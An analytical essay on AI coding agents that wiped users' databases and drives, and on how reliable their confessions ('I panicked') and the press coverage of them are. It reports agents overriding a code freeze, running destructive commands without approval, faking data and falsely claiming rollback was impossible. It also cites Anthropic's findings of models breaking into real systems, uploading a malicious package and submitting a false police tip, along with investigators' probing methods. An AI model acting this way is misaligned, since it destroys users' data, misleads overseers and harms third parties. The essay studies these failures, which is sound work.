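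The eleven warnings come from the same video, in which Lemkin said, according to The Register, that he had told the agent "not to do this". The Economic Times took "this" to mean changing code, and Cybernews put the quotation after a sentence about unauthorised code changes. Other reports linked the warnings more closely to the deletion. A radio item, iHeart's *AI Deletes Developer's Database, Says It "Panicked"*, paired them with the code freeze. Audience Intelligence's *Twelve days into the experiment* called them "eleven explicit freeze commands". Leo's Lightbulbs reported eleven commands of "don't touch prod", meaning the production system, a quotation that matches neither version of what Lemkin said in the video.

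If the video predates the deletion, he can't have been talking about that night's freeze. He may have meant the invented people, an earlier freeze, or the overwriting of his code, which he complained about on the podcast. The version in Leo's Lightbulbs has the least support. It also best fits a story about panic, because destroying a database after eleven orders to leave it alone sounds like losing one's nerve.

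Some of the mixing probably began with headlines. Cybernews' headline lists a wiped database, 4,000 fabricated users and "lies to cover its tracks", and readers naturally take that as the order of events. The article itself, however, says the agent used fake data to conceal bugs. By the end of 2025, some writers had made the order explicit. flyingpenguin's *AI Coding Tools Are Destroying Data and Drives Without Warning* quotes a news report in which Replit's tool deleted the database and "then lied about the matter", producing fake data to hide its mistakes.

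Smaller details also changed. iHeart, which credits PC Gamer, said the agent panicked "when a command didn't work", but the agent had written that it panicked in response to empty queries. The item ends with a joke that Replit's AI is prone to "self-admitted panic attacks", which suggests a lasting condition, though the agent's statement was one sentence about one night.

### From database to code base

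Lemkin lost the records in his database, but NDTV reported that the tool had deleted "an entire code base of another firm". A code base is the set of files that make up a program. ITPro describes a lost codebase in its first paragraphs and a lost database in the next. Gizmodo uses "Codebase" in its headline and refers to the database in its text.

The error most likely began with a single headline. A post on Reddit's r/Futurology forum said that Replit's agent had "wiped a company's code base in a test run and lied about it". It drew 5,875 upvotes, according to Audience Intelligence, which lists it next to a Business Insider report of 22 July on the same apology. NDTV and ITPro also use the phrase "test run", so they may have had the same source. The term "code freeze" probably added to the confusion, since it suggests that code was at risk. The error makes the loss sound worse than it was,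 because Lemkin lost the app's records but not the app itself.

Some reports also repeated as fact the agent's false claim that rollback was impossible. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* said that Replit had no rollback features and that "Everything was lost". Athrappully wrote that Lemkin had "no ability to roll back the changes", but quoted Masad a few paragraphs later on the one-click restore. The OECD entry bases its classification of the event partly on "permanent data loss". The AI Incident Database, whose summary has a named editor, correctly recorded that the system had "incorrectly claimed rollback was impossible".

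These mistakes are the best evidence for doubting the claim of panic. In both cases the agent made a statement about itself or its platform, and writers repeated it as fact. SFist reports that Replit attributed the rollback statement to "hallucination", the usual term for fluent but false model output. SFist's report includes no similar comment from the company about the panic.

### A defence of the coverage

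Some of this coverage is defensible. The agent did write that it had panicked, and Lemkin published the screenshots. A program that wipes a database and then gives a frightened person's excuse is news, whether or not the excuse is true. Lemkin used the words "rogue" and "lied" before they appeared in headlines. He also wrote on 18 July that the agent "hid and lied about it", so reporters who described a cover-up were following their source, even when they got the method wrong. Nobody outside Replit had the logs, and reporters normally attribute statements they can't verify. Most of the reports in the table met that standard.

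Attribution helps readers only if they know what sort of speaker is being quoted. When an airline's spokesman explains a crash, readers can guess at his interests and at what he has probably seen. Few people can judge as well how reliable a language model's account of itself is. The placement of the quote also matters. Landymore introduces the agent's words with "Explaining what happened", and the only other explanation in the article is a general remark that AI tools are prone to defying instructions and making things up. A careful reader will notice that the explanation is the agent's, but will still come away with panic as the only specific reason given.

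A report could avoid this by giving another cause, as heise did by describing the shared database. Fortune, NDTV, SFist and Tom's Hardware mention separating the databases only as one of the fixes Masad promised, so readers have to infer that the lack of separation was part of the problem. One more sentence explaining this would have improved each report's accuracy more than removing the word "panicked".

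Lemkin was more sceptical of the agent's explanation than much of the coverage was. On a later episode of the podcast, which SaaStr also wrote up, he said that Claude tries to comply with a first request, begins to cheat on the second and makes things up on the third. He warned that an agent with database access will change things without telling the user and "will lie about why it did it". That morning, he had asked Claude whether an agent could ever be trusted with production data. It answered "Of course not", and he remarked that it might have said yes just to please him.

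His word "lie" is also questionable, because it implies that the agent knew the real reason and concealed it. At one point he corrected himself and said that Claude speaks truthfully about facts "it has made up". That is closer to confabulation, in which the agent would not know the real reason or intend to deceive. Both descriptions cast doubt on the claim that it panicked.

How readers took the word is harder to establish. The first comment under the Tom's Hardware article asked how an AI can "panic" and whether "bug" wouldn't be the right term. Another reader answered that it can't, and that a model asked for its reasons produces an excuse common enough in its training text to be plausible. A third replied, "You're fired!" Readers of a hardware site are probably harder to mislead than most. Many developers were also wary of AI tools by then. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which ITPro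 cites, 84% used or planned to use them and 46% did not trust their accuracy. Neither the comments nor the survey measures the effect of the word itself. That would take an experiment in which two groups read the same report, with "panicked" in only one version, and then divided the blame between the agent, the company and the user.

### Who was at fault

The word "panicked" could plausibly assign blame to the agent by presenting it as the one who acted, while also partly excusing it, since people judge a panicked mistake less harshly than a deliberate one. "Lied" and "cover-up" instead imply a culprit calm enough to plan. SFist's headline describes the agent as panicking, deleting data and then hallucinating a cover-up, three descriptions that would be hard to reconcile in one person. All of these words keep attention on the agent, while most of the serious argument was about the people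 who made it and those who used it.

The Stack blamed Lemkin, writing in its opening sentence that "a vibe-coding CEO" had "managed to delete the production database". It then asked whether he was foolish enough to scold a model like a difficult employee, gullible enough to believe its output without reading the manual, or trolling for attention. The editor conceded in an aside that scolding a model sometimes works. The complaint about the manual is partly fair, since the manual did describe rollbacks.

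Others blamed Replit. Richard Bird, chief security officer at Singulr AI, told CPO Magazine that the episode exposed a "fundamental lack" of good development practice and controls in Replit's platform. He was especially critical of the company for separating development from production only after 30 million users had signed up. Some commenters at Tom's Hardware asked why the AI had access to production databases in the first place. The AI Incident Database names Replit among the alleged developers and deployers and lists Lemkin and SaaStr among those harmed. However, its automatic classifier lists "AI" as the main cause of the risk, roughly as the headlines did.

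The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Clanker*, argues that people should never blame the machine. In ordinary English, he writes, an agent acts on someone's behalf, makes decisions and can take the blame for them, so calling a language model with tools an "agent" invites people to blame an abstract machine. He argues that a machine can't be responsible, and "whoever is wielding it is". He writes of a Claude-based agent that deleted a database at another company in April 2026: "it was not at fault, you were." He prefers "clanker" because it creates distance, though he acknowledges that some readers heard it as a slur.

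His argument doesn't require models to be simple or unlike people. Five months earlier, Ronacher (2025) had written that he could no longer think of them as "mere token tumblers", that they have human tendencies, and that he was finding it harder not to form bonds with some of them. He still held that agency and responsibility should remain with humans. On this view, if the Replit agent did have some internal state that resembled panic, a report of it would describe how the tool failed, and people would still be responsible.

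The principle is harder to apply to Lemkin than to the case Ronacher had in mind, in which the founder of PocketOS, a software company, put a coding agent to work on the firm's own systems in April 2026. *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI* (Boran, 2026) quotes a popular verdict that the disaster was "100% this guy's fault" and finds it harsh but "not entirely wrong". On Replit, at least two parties were wielding the tool. Lemkin typed the requests, while Replit had chosen the models, given the agent write access and set up one database for everything. Replit also promoted its service with the story of an operations manager who had "0 coding skills", as The Register noted, so it could hardly expect customers to spot the danger in a shared database.

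Lemkin was partly to blame, because he kept real records in the app even after the agent had overwritten his data and faked test results. But only Replit could enforce a freeze. Masad accepted most of the responsibility on the company's behalf when he replied that such a deletion "should never be possible", and he didn't mention the agent's panic.

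## Confessions by other coding agents

Several other coding agents destroyed users' data between July 2025 and April 2026 and then wrote about what they had done. Some of those users published more than Lemkin did, including session records and their own analyses, so readers can compare what the agents wrote with what happened.

### Two apologies from Google's agents

Gemini CLI is a Google coding agent that runs in a command-line window. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, asked it to move files from some coding experiments into a new folder. Gupta is not a developer, and called himself a "curious product manager" in remarks quoted by Slashdot.

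According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed moving the files to a new folder. The `mkdir` command it ran to create that folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to that folder's name, and the next file moved the same way then replaces it. The database's own entry, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, records that the moves overwrote all but one of Gupta's files.

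LatestLY reports that Gupta couldn't find the new folder, saw that the old one was empty and asked the agent to put the files back. The agent tried to move them out of the new folder, which had never existed. After several failures it wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." A commenter reproduced more of the message in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, a discussion thread started by the user anuraag2601. The agent wrote that a review of its commands confirmed its "gross incompetence", that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", and that its later commands had sent the files to "an unknown location".

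This diagnosis is better than any in Lemkin's screenshots. The agent named the command that failed, which matches Gupta's reconstruction. It could work this out from its context window, which held its earlier commands and the results of its failed searches. But it was wrong to say the files were in an unknown location, because it had overwritten them one after another. That error matters to someone who wants the data back, since they might search for files that had been overwritten. The agent also blamed its incompetence without mentioning that it never checked whether the folder existed before moving anything into it.

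Gupta's reconstruction may not be fully independent, since he read the agent's explanation before writing his own. However, his bug report includes what the AI Incident Database calls a "purported record" of the full session, so other people can check the order of the commands, which nobody can do for the Replit deletion.

Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in agent, produced a similar apology in late 2025. According to Windows Central, a user identified as Tassos M. was troubleshooting an app and asked the agent to clear its cache of temporary files so that he could restart the server. The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive While Clearing Project Cache*. That command deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation, and `d:\` is the whole drive.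 His attempts to recover the data largely failed.

He asked the agent whether he had ever allowed it to wipe the drive. Like Lemkin's question about the freeze, the question already contained the accusation. The agent answered that he "absolutely did not", and added that it was "horrified" to see that its command appeared to have targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder. When he told it he had lost everything, it replied that it was "absolutely devastated to hear this", Futurism reports.

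The agent was right about the command, which it had just looked up in the logs of an earlier step. It didn't explain why the path was wrong, and the published extracts don't mention Turbo mode, the setting that let it run commands without the user's approval. Slashdot reports that other Reddit users criticised Tassos M. for using that setting, and that he accepted some of the responsibility.

The agent's language became more emotional between the two replies, but its explanation didn't improve. A person might also sound more upset after hearing how a mistake had hurt someone. Still, the agent had already written that it had wiped the drive, and the user's message expressed his distress without adding any information about the cause.

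Another Antigravity user described losing a C: drive in *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum. The agent wrote that it felt "useless" because it could not undo the damage. It blamed "a code error" and called the loss an "unprecedented disaster", although it had no way of knowing what had happened to other users. The most useful part of its message was ordinary technical advice on recovery software, such as installing it from an external USB drive to avoid writing over the lost files.

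### A deletion without a confession

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches courses on data and machine learning. In February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the platform's database and the rest of its live system. Grigorev's detailed analysis, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, published under the name alexeyondata, barely mentions the agent's apology.

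The deletion involved Terraform, a program that builds servers, databases and networks from written descriptions. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the real resources it manages. `terraform plan` shows the changes Terraform would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file.

Grigorev wanted to host a new website on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had just changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform, he saw that it was creating a long list of new resources, so he stopped it and asked why. The agent answered that Terraform was running as if nothing existed.

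That answer was correct and led him to the missing file. He had asked a "why" question about a program whose output the agent could read, so the agent didn't have to describe any state of its own.

Some duplicate resources already existed by then, and Grigorev told the agent to delete them. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new machine and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. He didn't notice. The agent then said it would use `terraform destroy`, because the resources had been created with Terraform and removing them the same way would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue.

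Here the agent gave its reason before the deletion, so it cannot have invented the reason to explain the damage. But it did not mention the swap of state files that made the command dangerous. Terraform had created both the duplicates and the live platform, and after the swap the state file pointed to the platform.

When the site went down, he asked the agent where the database was. According to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, it replied, "Oh, sorry, your database is gone." He didn't report asking it to explain its actions, and it produced no list of failings. He worked out the sequence of events and wrote that the incident was his own fault because he had relied too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested.

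AWS support staff confirmed that the request they received was to delete the backups as well as the database. They also found one remaining snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see from his account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. If Grigorev had asked Claude whether the data was recoverable, Claude couldn't have seen that snapshot either.

Reporters can also oversimplify a technical cause. A Fortune (2026) article traced the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but if the agent had run `terraform destroy` with the new state file, Terraform would have deleted only the resources in that file. The command deleted the live platform because the old state file had replaced the new one.

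### The token and the backups at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. When someone asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the specific safety rules it had broken.

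The agent could do this because it had found an access token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove that it has permission. The service checks the token, not the sender's intentions, so an agent that finds a token in a file can do whatever the token allows. PocketOS had not realised that this one allowed deletions, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*. Railway's system accepted the request without asking for confirmation. The backups could undo a bad edit, but they were on the same volume, or storage disk, as the live data, so deleting the volume removed both.

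The list of broken rules explains very little of this. It suggests that the agent could recite its instructions after violating them, as Lemkin's agent did with replit.md, but it doesn't show why the instructions failed. A token with narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS's database even if the agent had broken the same rules.

Crane put the confession in his headline but didn't treat it as the main explanation. He wrote that the important story was the "systemic failures" of two heavily marketed vendors, Cursor and Railway. Others blamed him instead.

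The agent's purpose is less certain than its action. Crane said it deleted the volume to fix a mismatch in login credentials. The Verge advised readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" because some of them came from the chatbot itself. Most of the Replit coverage nine months earlier lacked that caution. Railway's records could confirm that the request arrived and which token came with it, but not why the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting the volume. Any reasoning the agent generated before the request would be better evidence of its purpose than the confession, though Grigorev's case shows how incomplete such reasoning can be. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

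### How Anthropic investigated its own models

Companies that develop models can investigate an incident more thoroughly than their customers can. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's tests and everyday work in which Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. Some exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, some got around restrictions on data, and one submitted a sensitive form. None of these actions was a deletion, and Anthropic says they had minimal real-world impact, but they raise the same question as the Replit case of how to establish what an agent did and why.

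On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form during a test, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The test required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about the homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic pointed out that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. It also reported that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

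Anyone with the log, the web page and the instructions could establish all of this without asking Haiku for its reasons. Anthropic was more cautious about those reasons, writing that the model "appears" to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, and that further analysis might change this view. It attributed most of the other incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The term describes a pattern in what the models did, not what they felt, and it doesn't explain why they persist.

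The tip is itself a false self-report, because Haiku responded to a request for witnesses by writing down a memory it could not have had. Lemkin asked the Replit agent to explain itself as the culprit, and it is at least possible that "panicked" came about in a similar way. The models and tasks were different, however, and Haiku was filling in a form, not answering questions about its own conduct.

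A log can go unread for months. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it, and the Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic had good reason to be careful about motives. On 30 July it had reported that Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises, apparently because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based that explanation on the models' own reasoning text. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone.

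The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Investigators later showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had seen during the exercise, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of cases during the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on, but found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

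The investigators also questioned the model by cutting the transcript off at a chosen point and inserting a question. They could repeat this with different wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. When they asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it dismissed that figure as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most.

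So a challenge can also make a model less willing to admit fault. Lemkin and Tassos M. got confessions, but Mythos 5 became more defensive. This may be because Mythos 5 was still in the middle of its task, while the other agents had already done the damage. The models' training may also explain the difference. In each case, the answer depended partly on how the person asked.

Anthropic says it still trusts a model's reasoning text and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But it no longer accepts them without a check.

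One of those checks is directly relevant to Lemkin's freeze. Investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context window, but stopped only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. An agent might therefore break an instruction partly because it has kept working since reading it. That explanation appears in none of the published confessions, and an agent would have difficulty discovering it from a single session. The result comes from one model in a hacking exercise a year after the Replit deletion, so it only suggests a possible cause of Lemkin's trouble.

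Anthropic was also investigating its own product. It has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to staff and transcripts so METR can examine the security incidents separately. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, said the October disclosures showed the need for this kind of outside verification.

### Comparing the accounts with the causes

The table sets each agent's account of a deletion beside the explanation that users, hosting companies or reporters put together from other evidence.

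| Agent | What the user had asked | What the agent wrote | What others found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | To restore the files | A folder command failed and the files went to "an unknown location" | The command failed and the moves overwrote the files |
| Antigravity, D: drive | Whether he had given permission | Its command hit the whole drive | The same command, in a mode that needed no approval |
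| Claude Code, DataTalks.Club | Where the database was | It was gone | An old state file listed the live platform |
| Cursor, PocketOS | To explain itself | It had broken a list of safety rules | A powerful token, no confirmation step, and backups on the same volume |

Like Lemkin's agent, these agents were most reliable about things they could reread. Gemini CLI and Antigravity each identified a faulty command from the record of what they had run, and the rules that Cursor's agent listed were presumably in its context window too. The agents did worse on things the record didn't show, such as where the files had gone.

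Most of the causes that users could act on were in the systems around the agents. In three of the four cases, the software ran the destructive command without requiring anyone's approval. Antigravity was in Turbo mode, Grigorev's timeline refers to a Terraform "auto-approve" command, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation. A company can add an approval step without knowing why the agent issued the command. Grigorev turned off automatic execution and now reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

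The tone of the agents' accounts partly followed the user's tone. Grigorev got a plain answer to a plain question, while Tassos M.'s accusing question drew an abject apology. Gemini CLI criticized itself most harshly, yet the reports mention no accusation beforehand, only a request to restore the files. The size of the loss or a run of failed attempts may have been enough to prompt the self-criticism. Gupta's session record would show whether he had scolded the agent first.

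"Horrified", "devastated" and "useless" all describe a reaction to damage that the agent had already done. Lemkin's agent made a much stronger claim when it wrote that it had "panicked", because it was describing a state that supposedly came before the command and caused it. The Antigravity agent's account of the faulty command does not depend on whether it was really horrified, but Lemkin's agent gave him the wrong cause if it did not panic.

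Nobody has counted how many agents delete data or how many of those then apologise, and a handful of publicised cases can't show how common this is. Users are more likely to publish a disaster than a near miss, and reporters are more likely to pick up a confession than a dull, accurate diagnosis, so accounts like Claude Code's are probably under-represented. The cases also differ in model, product, instructions and type of loss, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the user's question. To do that, researchers would have to ask the same model different questions at the same point in the same session, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

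The logs in these cases can show that a command ran, what it deleted and what the agent had read beforehand. They can't test a claim like "I panicked", because they would look the same whether or not an internal state resembling panic had helped produce the command.

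## How a model composes an answer to "why did you do that?"

An agent explaining a deletion can reread its log, but if the log can't show whether anything like panic occurred, the word "panicked" must come from somewhere else.

When Lemkin typed his question, software added it to the end of the context window. The model then generated an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computed a probability for every possible next token, and the software picked one and added it to the text. The agent had produced its commands that night the same way. The process doesn't switch to a separate source of information when a question is about the model's own conduct.

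### What the agent had to work with

The most useful material was the log of the commands the agent had run and their output. The context window also held the directives in replit.md, which the agent could copy word for word, and Lemkin's messages, one of which already contained the whole accusation. If the session still contained the exchange of 16 July, the agent could also read its earlier description of its conduct as "lazy and deceptive", a strong hint about what tone to use in the next confession.

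The rest came from training. A language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, which includes apologies, engineers' incident reports and a lot of fiction. In such texts, people who do something rash after an alarming discovery often say they panicked. Later training on human ratings adds a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Anthropic research from 2023 traced the tendency to this kind of training, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly.

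These materials are enough to produce the agent's statement that it "panicked". A question that begins "why did you" calls for an answer that begins "because I" and gives a motive. The log contained some empty query results, followed by a command that the agent should not have run. People often explain a sequence like that by saying they panicked. Once the word was in the text, the model had to continue from it, and "instead of thinking" is a natural continuation. The process did not require checking the word against a record of the agent's state.

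Post-hoc narration doesn't require any intention to deceive, and it can produce a true explanation when the usual cause of such an action happens to be the actual one.

### What the log leaves out

A log records the command that an agent ran but not the alternatives. If, just before the push, the model gave a 60% probability to the command and 30% to a message asking Lemkin for permission, the log would show only the command. It also wouldn't show what made the command likely, which may have been the empty results, a tendency to push after every schema change, or the distance between the freeze instruction and the end of the text.

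Any reasoning text the agent generated would narrow this gap, but it would contain only the reasons the model put into words. Grigorev's case showed how much those can leave out.

However, a model can have some access to its earlier processing. Most language models are transformers, which compute several layers of internal vectors (lists of numbers) for each token they read or write. The software normally stores some of these results, and a mechanism called attention draws on them when the model generates later tokens. Computations from when the agent chose its command could therefore influence its explanation, and they may carry information that isn't in the visible text.

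This access can survive a pause in the conversation. If the software discards the stored results, the same model will compute practically the same ones when it rereads the same text. The results are lost if the platform has cut or summarised part of the text, or if a different model is now reading it. A change of model is a real possibility here, since Lemkin's project reportedly used two. Even with the same model and text, later tokens don't receive the final layer's output, from which the model computes its probabilities. All they receive from it is the token that the software picked.

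So a model can in principle report on a past state. To study whether it actually does so when someone asks about its motives, researchers have to examine its internals.

### One log and three questions

This invented example shows how much a question can affect the answer. Suppose an agent's log has four entries. The first is a standing instruction that forbids changes without permission. The second is a query for contacts that returns no rows. In the third, the agent runs `npm run db:push` and the tool prints "No changes detected". The fourth is another query, which also returns no rows. The answers below are predictions based on the mechanism, not test results.

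A user might ask, "Why did you ignore my instructions and destroy my data?" The user is assuming that the agent destroyed something, and the log contains only one command that could have done so, the push. The agent would probably answer by naming the push, quoting the instruction and giving a motive such as panic, carelessness or overconfidence. The log supports the part about the instruction, but the tool's output is evidence against the claim that the push destroyed anything.

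A neutral user might ask the model to list the commands with their outputs and identify any command that could have removed rows. The model then has to write out "No changes detected" before it names a cause, which makes it more likely to conclude that the log doesn't show what emptied the table. It is unlikely to mention panic, because the user hasn't asked for a motive.

The third user asks, "Why did you delete the backup as well?" No entry mentions a backup, and a careful model would point this out. A more sycophantic model might accept the premise and answer that it deleted the backup to remove inconsistent copies. The Replit agent's false claim that it had destroyed every version of the database could have arisen this way, but nobody has published the exact wording of Lemkin's question.

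The past is the same in all three cases, so if the stated cause changes with the question, part of it comes from the question. A proper test would reset the session before each question, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Otherwise the model composes its second answer from text that includes its first. Lemkin asked his questions one after another, and by the time he asked why, the agent had already written that it had made a catastrophic error.

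### Five readings of "I panicked"

The sentence could be true, or it could be false in more than one way. The table gives five readings and something a researcher could check for each.

| Reading | Where the word comes from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| True report | A state resembling panic helped to cause the command and later the word | Changing the state changes the answer, even if the text stays the same |
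| Correct inference | Signs of the state in the log | Other careful readers of the log agree, and removing the signs changes the answer |
| Post-hoc narration | The usual explanation for such an action | The model explains a command just as readily when a researcher has slipped it into the log |
| Role-play | The part of a contrite employee | Giving the model another part, such as an outside auditor, changes the answer |
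| Lie | A wish to hide a different reason | The hidden reason shows up in reasoning text or internal activity |

Some of these explanations can be true together. Role-play mostly explains the tone of the confession, while narration explains where the stated cause came from. An agent might give the right cause or invent one whether it writes as a contrite employee or in the style of a dry incident report.

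To infer correctly that it had panicked, the agent would have needed evidence such as a burst of hasty commands or reasoning text full of alarm. The published messages contain nothing like that. The agent cited the empty queries, but those are only a reason someone might panic.

The case for a lie is weak too. A liar usually gains something, whereas the Replit agent made itself look worse than the facts did. It may have been giving Lemkin the kind of answer he seemed to want, which, unlike lying, wouldn't require it to know the real reason for its actions. *Beyond bullshit* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) bases its case about chatbot apologies on the linguistic agency that a serious apology requires and the moral agency without which it wouldn't matter. Lying presumably requires linguistic agency as well. If chatbots lack it, the confession was neither a real apology nor a real lie, and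 role-play is a more natural description.

The agent's explanation could still be a true report. The main evidence against this is that the agent gave two different accounts of its thinking that night without learning anything new in between. The change is easy to explain if the agent was narrating, because each account only had to be plausible.

### How people explain their own choices

People do something similar when they explain their own behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people misreported the causes of what they did, and added several new ones. In one, 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

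Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked to explain a response judge what would plausibly cause it, rather than consulting a memory of their mental processes. The weave of a stocking is a believable reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table. An older experiment by the psychologist Maier shows how a plausible cause can displace the real one in people's explanations. His subjects had to solve a puzzle by tying a weight to a cord. Seeing a cord set in motion helped them, but seeing a weight twirled on a cord did not. The subjects who saw the useless hint first all credited it and denied that the useful one had played any part.

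In Lemkin's case, the push command may have been like the useless hint. It was in the log and broke a rule, so it looked like a cause whether or not it had removed any data.

Reports of fear don't seem to be an exception. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1967 study by Valins and Ray in which people afraid of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds weren't their heartbeats, but when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, the two groups' answers didn't differ.

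The most useful experiment for judging a model's self-report is by Nisbett and Bellows. Subjects read a job applicant's file, rated her on four qualities, and then stated how much each rating had been influenced by details such as her looks or a spilled cup of coffee. Observers who hadn't read the file guessed how such details would influence their own ratings. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the quality. For intelligence, both groups were also right, and the subjects' reports correlated at 0.94 with the measured effects. That correlation was −0.31 for likability and close to zero for the other two qualities.

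Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is no evidence of self-awareness if an observer with a general description could have done as well. An investigator could apply the same standard to the Replit agent by giving its log to another model and asking why the agent ran the command. If the other model also wrote "panicked", the agent's answer would deserve no more weight than the other model's. If the original model did better, the result would be harder to interpret. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict its own outputs better than a second model does simply because the two had different training data or biases.

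The 1977 conclusions about people have been challenged. Critics disputed the statistics in the job-applicant experiment, and a reanalysis found signs that the subjects had some access to their own mental processes. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes Ericsson and Simon's 1984 argument that verbal reports could again serve as a rich source of data. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that a trained person interrupted during a process might report it accurately, though they expected accuracy to fall as time passed.

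Split-brain patients provide more dramatic examples. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of their brains to treat epilepsy. In most people, only the left half can speak. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a patient who stood up after the right half of his brain received the written command "stand up". When the experimenter asked why, he answered, "Oh, I needed to stretch." *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts another experiment, in which the right half of a patient's brain saw a snow scene and the left half saw a chicken claw. His left hand picked out a shovel to go with the snow. When asked why, he began "Oh, that's simple" and explained his choice by talking about chickens.

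The speaking half had seen the action but not the instruction that caused it, much as an agent may be able to read in a log which command it ran but not why it chose that command. But the comparison depends on a simplified picture of these patients. de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) report in *Split-Brain* that the patients' control of action stays largely unified and that they can often report the presence and position of things on either side of their visual field. A patient who said he had seen "nothing" may have meant that he couldn't name what he saw.

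Healthy people can also explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of 354 swaps at the time. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices, and some cited a feature that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, so some trace of the real choice could survive. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented this "choice blindness" as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research.

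A researcher could run a similar experiment on a coding agent by replacing one command in its log and asking why it ran the substitute. The human results show that a confident false explanation can be sincere, so Lemkin had no need to assume that the agent was lying. Even a human engineer's "I panicked" wouldn't settle what caused a deletion. But the results don't establish that models explain themselves by the same process as people.

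### When a model's report counts as introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) defines introspection in a way that doesn't depend on consciousness. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report, so a lucky guess doesn't qualify.

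Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Some of the other steps could loosely correspond to real processing, such as activity representing the features of elephants, but Comșa and Shanahan thought it far more likely that the model was imitating human writers. The Replit confession is similar in form, because it also gave a human account of what the model had just done.

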